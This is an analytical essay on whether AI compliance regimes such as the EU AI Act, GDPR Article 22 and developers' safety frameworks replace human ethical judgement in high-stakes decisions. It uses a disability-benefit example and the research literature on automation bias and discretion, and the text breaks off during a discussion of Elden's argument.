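# Does AI safety compliance replace human ethical judgement in high-stakes decisions?

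## What the claim says and what it would take to test it

Governments and companies now use software, some of it built with artificial intelligence, in high-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, income or legal position. To keep that software safe, legislators and organisations have built compliance regimes, made up of the laws, standards, internal policies, audits and checks that a system or organisation must satisfy before it may act. Critics object that these regimes lead people to ask whether an act is permitted instead of whether it is right, and that nobody is held responsible when the act turns out badly.

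Suppose a woman claims disability benefit and misses a medical assessment. Her file reaches an official whose screen shows a recommendation to refuse, with the word "cleared" beside it. A hospital letter further down the file shows that she was on a ward that day. The software is decision support, which means that it recommends while the official formally decides. The word "cleared" is a permission, meaning that a rule, an audit, a person or a program has allowed an action to go ahead. The official has discretion, which is some room to depart from the general rule in a particular case, and could use it to override the recommendation. Doing that well takes ethical judgement, which means that someone weighs the reasons for and against refusing this woman and can give those reasons and answer for them. If the official sees "cleared" and sends the refusal, and would have sent it whatever the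 letter contained, then the permission has settled the decision and the reasons it leaves out do not affect the outcome. This is substitution, and the dispute is over how often it happens and what causes it.

Critics of compliance tend to use "cleared" in three senses without distinguishing them. On the adoption reading, it means that the software passed an audit last spring. Any replacement of ethical judgement then happened when managers treated the certificate as settling whether to use the software, and never asked whether one missed appointment is a decent reason to stop a sick person's income. On the deference reading, it means that the recommendation in this woman's case passed the program's own checks, and the official took that as settling her case. On the gate reading, the program itself blocks or allows the act. It let the refusal through, and would have blocked an approval because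 the assessment date was missing, whatever the official thought.

The readings of the claim need different evidence. An experiment on how officials treat recommendations can't tell us about a program that gives them nothing to reject, and training officials to think harder will not help with such a program. The problems these readings describe can also reinforce one another. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight, in which a person monitors an automated system and can correct, reject or stop it. Many of the documents treat this oversight as what makes a government's use of an algorithm permissible. If Green is right that people mostly cannot do the job, the arrangement is circular, because the agency may use the software on the grounds that an official will check it, while the official trusts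 the software because the agency adopted it.

### Judgement and calculation

The criticism rests on a contrast between judgement and calculation that predates the software. In 1971 The New York Review of Books published "Lying in Politics", an essay by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on the Pentagon Papers, the leaked Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Arendt described advisers who came to government from universities and think tanks, equipped with game theory and systems analysis, and who attached percentages to the risks and returns of each option. "The problem-solvers did not judge, they calculated," she wrote. She argued that relying on the odds is safe only for a gambler who stakes money he can spare. Even if an action is four times as likely to avoid a general war as to start one, those odds don't entitle a government to choose it, because the loss if war came would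 be enormous and nobody can calculate it.

A decision theorist would answer that a proper calculation already accounts for enormous losses by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size. Arendt's point is strongest when nobody can honestly put a number on the loss, because the calculation doesn't account for that case.

Two details of the essay matter for the compliance debate, though people who borrow its slogan usually omit them. First, the intelligence reports in the Papers were, by Arendt's account, astonishingly accurate. The decision makers had the relevant facts, much as the official has the hospital letter, but did not change course. Second, Arendt expressly declined to treat the advisers' methods as the root of the disaster. Cold War ideology came before those methods, and because the policy aimed at an image of American power, its makers had little use for facts about Vietnam.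 Likewise, people may already be indifferent before a permission gives them cover. Anyone who says that compliance *causes* people to stop judging has to rule that out.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, applied the contrast to computing. He wrote the 1966 chatbot ELIZA and was alarmed by how readily its users believed it was intelligent. According to Just Tech's summary, the central distinction in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976) is between deciding, a computational activity that can eventually be programmed, and choosing, which is the product of judgement and takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the passage where Weizenbaum applies this distinction to courts and psychiatry. Weizenbaum concedes that computers may reach correct decisions there in some cases, but argues that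 they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach those decisions on grounds that no human being should accept.

That objection would hold even with perfect accuracy, because it is a moral claim about which tasks to hand over, and no experiment could refute it. The claim about substitution, however, is about what people do once a permission exists, so evidence could show it to be false. The permission could even be a paper checklist with a stamp at the bottom, with no computer involved.

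### Rules, standards and the official's discretion

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule has clear definitions and fixed consequences, such as "refuse any claimant who misses an assessment". A standard leaves something for the decision-maker to judge, such as "refuse a claimant who misses an assessment without good reason". The hospital letter would probably decide the case under the standard, but it is irrelevant under the rule. Rules make decisions consistent and predictable, as Green explains, while standards let them take account of the particular case.

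*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, examines public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with work pressure in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Chang and Brewer (2022) stress that, in Lipsky's account, dense rules and clients' demands also constrain these officials. Lipsky called their position an "essential paradox" because they must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's situation, and every step towards one aim compromises the other.

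People want officials to have discretion because statutes have vague and conflicting goals and cases arise that no drafter foresaw, but they also fear it because it makes a citizen's income depend on the morals of whichever unelected official handles the case. The history of Dutch student grants, which *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces over several decades, supports both views. In the early years, officials knew many of the students, phoned to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept no proper accounts. They also gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for an education.

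The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step forced it to standardise the step before, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They still formally assessed each application, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button", which fits the deference reading. After a new statute in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer made the decision, and a person looked at the application only if the student formally objected. The Netherlands automated speeding fines in a similar way in 1990. Before then, a patrol officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera records the number plate, a computer issues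 a fixed fine, and the law no longer allows the reduction. This system is a gate, because in the ordinary case no official is involved who could defer to the computer.

Bovens and Zouridis hold that discretion still exists but has moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn statutes into decision trees and have to settle what every vague term means. The designers of the student grants system, for instance, had to interpret the provisions on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions, and that they decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. Software also selects most of the cases that officials still see, largely by flagging a risk of fraud.

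In later work, Zouridis and colleagues review one study in which inspectors found ways to protect their discretion, and another in which researchers concluded that front-line discretion was concealed but had not moved. The evidence also comes from what they call decision factories, large agencies that process routine cases under detailed law. Statutes in if-then form convert easily into code, but those that list interests for an official to weigh do not. Zouridis and colleagues do not extend their claim to schools, courts or social work.

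Still, moving judgement to the design stage gives defenders of compliance their best reply to the critics, which is that somebody did weigh reasons, for a whole class of cases, when the agency designed the system. The critics can answer that the designer never saw the hospital letter. Bovens and Zouridis partly agree with the critics. They argue that a system that cannot take account of circumstances is arbitrary because it is too rigid, just as the old official was arbitrary because of partiality.

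### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the critics' case is a chain:

1. Compliance produces a permission.
2. The permission takes account of fewer reasons than bear on the particular case.
3. The people who decide treat the permission as enough.
4. Their organisation makes it costly to depart from the permission, through workload, targets or the need to justify every override.
5. Acting under a permission, they feel less responsible and look less hard for the reasons it leaves out.
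6. Those reasons therefore stop changing what is done, which is substitution.
7. When harm follows, each party points to a clearance that someone else gave, and nobody answers for the outcome.

Premise 2 is true of nearly every rule. Rules often leave reasons out on purpose, and this does little harm by itself. The argument depends mainly on premises 3 to 5, which are claims about behaviour, and any one of them could be false while the others are true. An official might defer to software out of overconfidence in it, for example, while under no pressure from superiors and still feeling responsible. The argument has fewer steps on the gate reading, because a program that issues the fine itself does so without anyone deferring to it.

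The step from 6 to 7 is not automatic either. A court can hold an agency liable for a decision that no one thought about. Whether substitution occurred is therefore a separate question from whether it leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should answer but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

### Three tests of substitution

To test for substitution, an experimenter can check whether decisions still change with reasons that the permission leaves out. One such reason might be a hospital letter in a claimant's file. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials who see no "cleared" mark refuse 60% of claims without the letter and 30% with it, while officials who see the mark refuse 70% and 65%. The letter lowers refusals by 30 percentage points in the first group but only 5 in the second, so the mark has removed five-sixths of the letter's effect. If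 the second group had instead refused 80% and 50%, the mark would have made officials harsher, but there would be no substitution because the letter would still have lowered refusals by 30 points. The experiment needs the group without the mark because, if the letter had no effect there either, its lack of effect in the other group would not be evidence that the permission caused it.

One test is whether anyone refuses what is permitted. Agencies can often check this from their own records, which makes it the easiest test to run, but it is also the easiest to misread. An official who never overrides the program may have one that is never wrong, while an official who overrides it constantly may be doing so merely because they saw a car. Refusals are informative when they cluster in cases involving a reason the program omitted. Where software leaves no one in a position to refuse, as with the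 Dutch speeding fines, the test is whether a manager or minister has ever turned down a system that had passed all its checks.

One test is whether someone can give reasons for a decision beyond "it was allowed". People are good at coming up with reasons afterwards, so the answer counts for more if they give it before anyone knows the outcome, and if it differs between cases that differ. The reasons can come from someone other than the official, such as the system's designer. Bovens and Zouridis accept that a large welfare state can no longer account for its decisions in every case, and they ask for openness about the algorithms and how designers arrived at them. A designer who ignores hospital letters could pass the test by arguing that exceptions had invited abuse and that appeals catch the genuine cases. Even if that argument is bad, it is a reason that others can dispute.

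The comparison has to be with decisions people really make, not with those of an ideal official who reads every page. Lipsky's officials had too many clients and too little time, and they coped by inventing routines that also excluded reasons from consideration. A test also has to measure how accurately people decide unaided before treating the loss of unaided judgement as a harm. Bovens and Zouridis report early research in comparable Dutch agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials still leaned on it too heavily. This is a case of automation bias, which is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that an official at a screen, half deciding and half accepting, may be worse than either the old case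 officer or a fully automated system.

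## How legal compliance turns an ethical question into a condition for use

Legislators who allow software into high-stakes decisions usually attach conditions, and one of the most common is that a person stays involved. Much of the law on automated decisions depends on this official, who partly makes the decision and partly accepts what the software shows. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, attaches many conditions to the systems it classes as high-risk. These conditions determine who has judged what before the official sees the word "cleared" on the screen.

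The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so claims by critics and defenders about how they affect judgement are still predictions. Companies and agencies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of their duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, according to National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

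### One benefits program under the AI Act

Suppose a software company used past claims to train the program in the disability case, then sold it to a public benefits agency. Under the Act, the company that develops the system is the provider, and the agency that uses it is the deployer.

The company first decides whether its program is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including public services. Under Article 6(3), however, a listed system is not high-risk if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and that it meets one of several conditions. One condition covers software that is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that no authority reviews this conclusion before the product goes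 on sale, and that officials may rely heavily on software that was only meant to support them. A company that exempts itself also avoids the Act's rules on human oversight, which are partly meant to counter that reliance. Under the Omnibus it must still document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. At this stage the company only has to work out which legal category its product belongs to, and nobody has to ask whether software should play any part in stopping a sick person's income.

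If the company accepts that the program is high-risk, Article 9 requires it to run a risk management system and judge how much risk is acceptable. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this approach to product safety law, which assumes that harm can be measured and compared with a baseline. They contrast it with fundamental rights law, where a court asks whether interfering with someone's rights is proportionate. The Act gives no specific guidance on what kind or degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable, so companies and agencies make much of that decision. The company might decide what rate of wrong refusals is tolerable, and the woman with the hospital letter could be one of the errors it has already accepted. In July 2026 the European Commission still had to issue guidelines on part of Article 9, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

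The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the company to design the program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it and, "in any particular situation", disregard or reverse what it recommends. The Act therefore does not tell officials to treat a clearance as enough. But on a narrow reading, the company has done its job once an override is possible, and it need not find out whether an official with a heavy caseload will ever use one.

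Before the benefits program goes on sale, the company selling it must itself confirm that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Annex III covers eight areas, and according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, only biometric systems can involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. Providers in the other seven areas use an internal procedure. Under that procedure, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the Act. The Omnibus amended Article 43, but its recitals describe changes that concern AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. On the adoption reading, then, the clearance that the agency's managers rely on may be the seller's assessment of its own product.

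The European Commission's *Article 26* page, as worded in May 2026 before the Omnibus, requires the agency, as a deployer, to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A public authority may not use a system of this kind that is missing from the EU database. The agency must also monitor the program and suspend it if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, so following the instructions is not a complete defence. But the agency itself judges whether it has staffed and run the program properly, and Article 26 does not oblige it to ask whether it should have bought the program. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that many deployers regard parts of compliance as "the vendor's job". This is one consultant's impression, but it fits the critics' prediction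 that each party will rely on a clearance from another.

The procedure comes closest to ethical judgement in Article 27, under which a public body must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page, also in the wording of May 2026, lists what the agency has to write down:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
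- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they risk;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

A conscientious person writing the assessment would notice here that people in hospital miss appointments. Yet no item on the list requires the agency to conclude that the benefits justify the harms, or to compare using the program with deciding claims without it. The agency must notify an authority of the results, but Article 27 does not require that authority's approval before the agency uses the program. In similar cases, the agency may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the company.

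A defender of the Act can reply that it was never meant to settle how a welfare state should treat claimants. Parliaments decide that in benefits law, and the AI Act adds further protection. This reply is good when the program applies the benefits law faithfully, but weaker when the law includes the words "without good reason" and the program checks only whether the claimant attended. The program has then changed the rule, and the company's conformity assessment may not have examined the change.

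### How an official's presence makes automation lawful

European data protection law gives the agency another reason to keep an official involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with adequate safeguards, or the person consents. The agency needs one of these exceptions if the program refuses the disability claim by itself, but if an official reads the recommendation and confirms it, the agency can argue that the right does not apply.

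Many legislators have followed this model. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict or regulate "solely" automated decisions, and all 20 are laws or proposed laws. Green objects that a person usually makes the final decision already when software is used in courts and child welfare, so these laws don't cover many of the most disputed cases. He also objects that such a law, read literally, doesn't apply if a person is even nominally involved, which gives an organisation a reason to add someone who approves everything. Twelve of the laws also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, but the person harmed has to know about the right and use it.

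Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, call the promotional version of this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures the public while leaving unclear what the human does. They also argue that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, gave companies a further incentive to describe their systems that way, because it excluded systems where a human played a role. Their paper is a polemic about language, and they do not count how often companies do this.

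Regulators saw the problem early. Green quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and from the UK regulator that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice went further in case C-634/21, which concerned a loan decision and a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, a decision can count as automated if it rested decisively on an earlier automated one, even if the person responsible had both the formal and the real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an agency whose officials fully understand automation bias could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

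The SCHUFA test is close to the idea of substitution because it looks at what the person did with the automated result and gives less weight to their job title. But a score can be decisive without replacing the lender's judgement. A lender may weigh everything else in the file, find nothing that counts against a low score, and follow it. The test is also hard to apply from outside. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. An applicant sees an official's name on the refusal, but it would be there whether the official spent an hour on the file or four seconds.

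#### Discretion as a safeguard

Another 14 documents in Green's survey require people to keep discretion. Ten of these concern risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. The best-known example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court required its scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool, and said that scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

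Green finds the reasoning contradictory. If scores may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway, providing them is pointless, and if they are to improve sentencing, they have to change some sentences. This objection is strongest against the court's reason for upholding this particular sentence and weaker against the general rule, since a score could be one factor among several and decide a few close cases without determining the rest. But a judge would then need to know how much the score had influenced the decision, and Green cites evidence that people often do not notice when algorithms change how they decide.

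The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input. None of them defines it precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the program, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Some guidance adds that if people agree with a program too often, regulators should treat its decisions as fully automated. Green thinks this is backwards. If a program is so unreliable that officials must keep overruling it, or if it ignores something essential, such as the reason for a missed appointment, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

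Green mainly argues that oversight requirements legitimise faulty systems. An agency can promote a program as more accurate than its staff and, when someone objects, answer that the staff will catch its mistakes. The Austrian employment service did something similar with an algorithm that helps determine what support job seekers receive. It praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. Green argues that the promise of oversight lets agencies avoid asking whether they should use the software in the decision at all. He would require them to justify its use publicly before they adopt it.

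The survey supports part of this charge by showing that lawmakers and agencies rely on human oversight and rarely cite evidence that it works. It cannot show that agencies would have rejected the software without an oversight requirement, so the claim that oversight causes adoption remains an inference. Some agencies might have bought the same program and used it without an official to oversee it. Green also chose ten of the 41 documents because they concern controversial tools, whose defenders had good reason to stress human discretion, so the proportions do not describe policy worldwide. The charge also depends on Green's view that people oversee software badly, though he acknowledges an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors.

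### The duty to make overseers aware of their bias

The drafters of the AI Act knew that people might defer to software. Article 14(4)(b) requires the company to supply its program in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of this tendency, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other bias, although people also make the opposite mistake and distrust good automated advice.

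Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between who has the awareness duty and who controls the causes of reliance on software. Article 14 places the duty on the company alone. The company controls the program's design, screen and instructions, while the agency controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect how far people rely on the software. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read a matching duty for the agency into Article 26, which requires competent and well-supported overseers. They call this reading plausible, but courts don't have to accept it.

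A company could try to meet its duty by having the official read a warning not to rely too much on the program and click to continue when she logs in. Laux and Ruschemeier expect many companies to interpret the provision this way, but they reject that interpretation. They argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, a company that never checks whether its warnings work has not complied. But constant warnings that the program's output might be wrong would encourage officials to overrule correct recommendations, and those errors would also harm claimants.

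Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision does not prove bias. The official may have agreed with the program for good reasons. Psychologists establish automation bias by studying many decisions under experimental conditions, which a court can seldom reproduce. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical approach. An expert might examine what officials had learned about the bias, or check the times in the log for signs that nobody was reading the files.

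Even an expert would need to know what the unbiased decision should have been. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the problem with software that selects job applicants for interview. Its provider has set a fairness threshold that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. The overseer might still consider the selection fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Even if the ratio had been 85%, courts could still have found the selection unlawful under EU discrimination law, because judges look at context and do not rely on a fixed ratio. An overseer who treats the 80% threshold as the answer is using it in place of the legal and ethical judgement she is there to make.

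*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise finds no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that a company could not keep using a warning that researchers had shown to be useless. The Omnibus relaxed a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to *ensure* that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, and now they have to take measures to *support* the development of that literacy. A training course could satisfy the new duty more easily, regardless of what the staff learned from it.

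### When compliance is mostly for show

An organisation can respond to a law by creating offices, policies and records that display compliance, whether or not its decisions change. Lauren Edelman and other sociologists of law call this symbolic compliance. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power makes the related criticism that auditors tend to inspect an organisation's systems of control more than the work those systems are supposed to control. None of this requires bad faith. A benefits agency might keep careful records of its officials' training because it can prove that it trained them but cannot easily tell whether they judge well.

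The EU's Digital Services Act, whose audits have already begun, offers an early example from a neighbouring field. It regulates online platforms, including how they decide which posts to remove. Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, describes how the Act affects the teams that make those decisions. Platforms must report each removal to an EU database, using categories that regulators chose. By October 2024 the database held more than nine billion reports, none of which showed what the post had said. Moderators could give "gender-based violence" as a reason for removal, but they had no such category for violence over sexual orientation.

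The largest platforms also undergo yearly audits of how they handle broad risks to values such as free expression, human dignity and children's rights. These values can conflict. The famous photograph of a naked, burned child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam is both a historical document and a picture of a suffering child, and a platform has to decide whether to show it. One auditor told Keller that he would ask what process the platform had used to reach its rule and what data justified it, rather than what the right rule was. Keller reports that compliance work has drawn staff away from judging posts and into procedures, and a moderator at a smaller platform complained of spending too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe".

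Critics of AI compliance fear this pattern, in which an outsider checks the procedure and nobody outside the company considers whether the result is right. But the evidence comes from conversations with people whose work had just become more bureaucratic, and Keller does not compare the quality of their decisions before and after. The auditor also had a good reason not to judge the result. Governments or their auditors would be controlling speech if they decided which lawful posts are acceptable, so the law deliberately leaves that judgement to the platform. Keller thinks much of the change is justified, because without standard procedures that outsiders can inspect, platforms "can only ever check their own homework".

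The AI Act's treatment of a benefits program looks worse by that measure. The company will produce a great deal of documentation and check it itself before the program goes on sale.

To show that compliance is only symbolic, a researcher would have to observe decisions as well as documents. Missing documents are also hard to interpret, because a company that has published no assessment under the AI Act may be breaking the law, or may have decided that its software is exempt or does not count as AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think that SCHUFA's own scoring system, for example, probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Researchers can learn less from which organisations have complied when the law gives them more freedom to decide whether it applies to them.

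### Letting software do the compliance

Some authors want to automate the permission itself. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, complains that existing laws and audits produce reports without answering whether a particular AI system may operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. His proposed remedy scores each planned use from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and professional norms, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. Regulators set a threshold for each score, depending on the country and the field. In simplified form, the rule is:

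approve if R ≥ τ_R, A ≥ τ_A, E ≥ τ_E, C ≥ τ_C and T ≥ τ_T; otherwise deny

Here R, A, E, C and T are the five scores in the order above, and each τ is the threshold for that score. The rule makes sense only if higher scores are always better, so a high R has to mean low risk, although Saparning defines R as the expected probability and severity of harm. In an invented example where every threshold is 70, a hospital system that scores 95 on four dimensions and 69 on human control fails, because high scores elsewhere can't make up for a low one. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's uncertainty range must also clear the threshold. A system that passes receives a digitally signed certificate that regulators can revoke and hospitals or insurers can check by computer.

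The design has advantages. A company could not pass by writing persuasively, because missing evidence blocks approval or sends the case to a person, and officials could not quietly change the rule after seeing the result. A policy can also approve a system on condition that a human keeps a veto. But a consideration that affects none of the five scores cannot affect the result, however important it is. As in the Dutch agencies, someone makes the ethical judgement at the design stage, when choosing the dimensions and thresholds. By the time a hospital manager sees "approved" on a screen, that judgement has already been turned into a number. The manager could still decline to use the system, but the formula cannot be used to predict whether managers would do so.

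A more modest proposal is to automate compliance without changing the content of the law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that future AI systems will be able to test other AI systems, file transparency reports, design staff training and correspond with regulators. Its argument is mainly about cost. Legislators worry that regulating AI too early will stifle useful products, so they could pass laws with "automatability triggers", which would delay the duties until AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Regulators might also accept the proper use of such tools as evidence that a company had complied. The paper concedes that automation would not remove some requirements, such as a compulsory six-month waiting period or tests that by their nature require a human tester.

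Automating compliance paperwork looks harmless or even better for many tasks. Copying log entries into a report takes no ethical judgement, and software may do it more accurately. The difficulty comes with documents meant to make the writer think. Article 27 of the AI Act already requires the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for rights impact assessments, "including through an automated tool", to simplify the duty. A tool that only stores the agency's answers changes little. But if it proposes the affected groups and likely harms, and an official accepts them, the official is relying on software to complete an assessment that was supposed to examine such reliance.

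### Whether paperwork can make people think

The best defence of documentation duties is that they add an occasion for ethical judgement in organisations that often would not deliberate at all without them. A benefits agency might otherwise buy the program because it is cheaper and never consider who would lose money by mistake. Article 27 requires the agency to write down which claimants face which harms, and to plan for complaints, before it sends the first refusal. Once it has written "people in hospital may miss assessments", it is harder for the agency to say later that nobody could have known. A dissenting employee, a journalist or a judge can also cite the record, if they can see it.

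There is little evidence for this defence. Keller describes the first platform audits as transformative for some teams, but the changes were mostly to priorities, budgets and reporting lines, and much of the attention moved to process. Laux and Ruschemeier mention efforts to reduce bias in courts, especially in the United States, by reminding decision-makers that they are fallible, slowing them down and recording their decisions to reveal patterns. They cite these efforts as precedents for raising awareness but report no figures on whether decisions improved.

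American environmental law has a longer history of requiring reflection. Federal agencies must prepare an impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* quotes a 2014 estimate from the US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that the average statement took 1,675 days and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. Agencies had time to deliberate, but these figures don't show whether anyone changed a plan because of a statement.

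To study the effect of Article 27, researchers could compare agencies that must assess a program with similar agencies that don't have to, and count how many in each group dropped the program, narrowed its use or added an exception for people in hospital. They would also need to know when each agency wrote its assessment, because an official who has already signed the contract has little reason to look for problems with the program. The earliest such comparison for the AI Act's stand-alone systems will come after December 2027.

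## How AI developers decide whether a model may be trained or released

Before a benefits agency can buy software built on a general-purpose AI model, the company behind the model has to decide whether to train it and then whether to release it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, make these decisions under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. These frameworks are already in use, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, and companies have rewritten them.

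A typical framework has four steps. The company describes a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. It then tests whether a new model has reached the threshold. If so, the company needs certain safeguards, and then someone decides whether to go ahead. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), security controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round the protections.

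### Who gives the permission

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may train or release. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose.

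The two executives have a lot of discretion. The officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear, and there is no formula for how strong an argument for safety has to be. Yet the policy requires each report to explain whether the company believes that the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require this of a benefits agency.

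Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

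Under both frameworks, a test result has no effect on a model's release until executives act on it. The danger is that they will treat a passed test as if it settled whether to release the model.

### What a threshold leaves open

Setting a threshold requires someone to choose what to measure. Anthropic wants to know when AI could dramatically speed up AI research. Its policy treats the threshold as crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, a gain of about 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

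In July 2026, Anthropic considered whether a threshold would be met if progress stayed at its normal rate but would have slowed sharply without AI's help. It decided that this case would not count, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The decision is defensible, but no test could have settled the question. Anthropic had already revised the threshold in April, and it writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

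The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced states. The threshold, last revised on 26 May 2026, now depends on whether a model could stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Two weeks after that revision, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer issues with a model. Anthropic wrote there that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

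Both statements can be true, because a model can help a team without replacing its best scientist. The dates don't show that Anthropic fitted the threshold to the model. But a reader who had only the 2025 wording might well have expected the opposite verdict. Whoever drafts the threshold therefore makes much of the judgement, as the designers of the Dutch student grants system did.

### Elden's case that nobody appears as the author

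Åke Elden argued in 2026 that algorithmic safety removes the moments at which anyone could take responsibility. A summary of his article *The Diffuse Void* by the consultancy OwnYourAI traces the argument to Arendt. Elden holds that judgement is a distinct act by an identifiable person, who claims it in public and risks the consequences. He contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers use to train chatbots to behave safely. Workers called annotators indicate which answers they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well.

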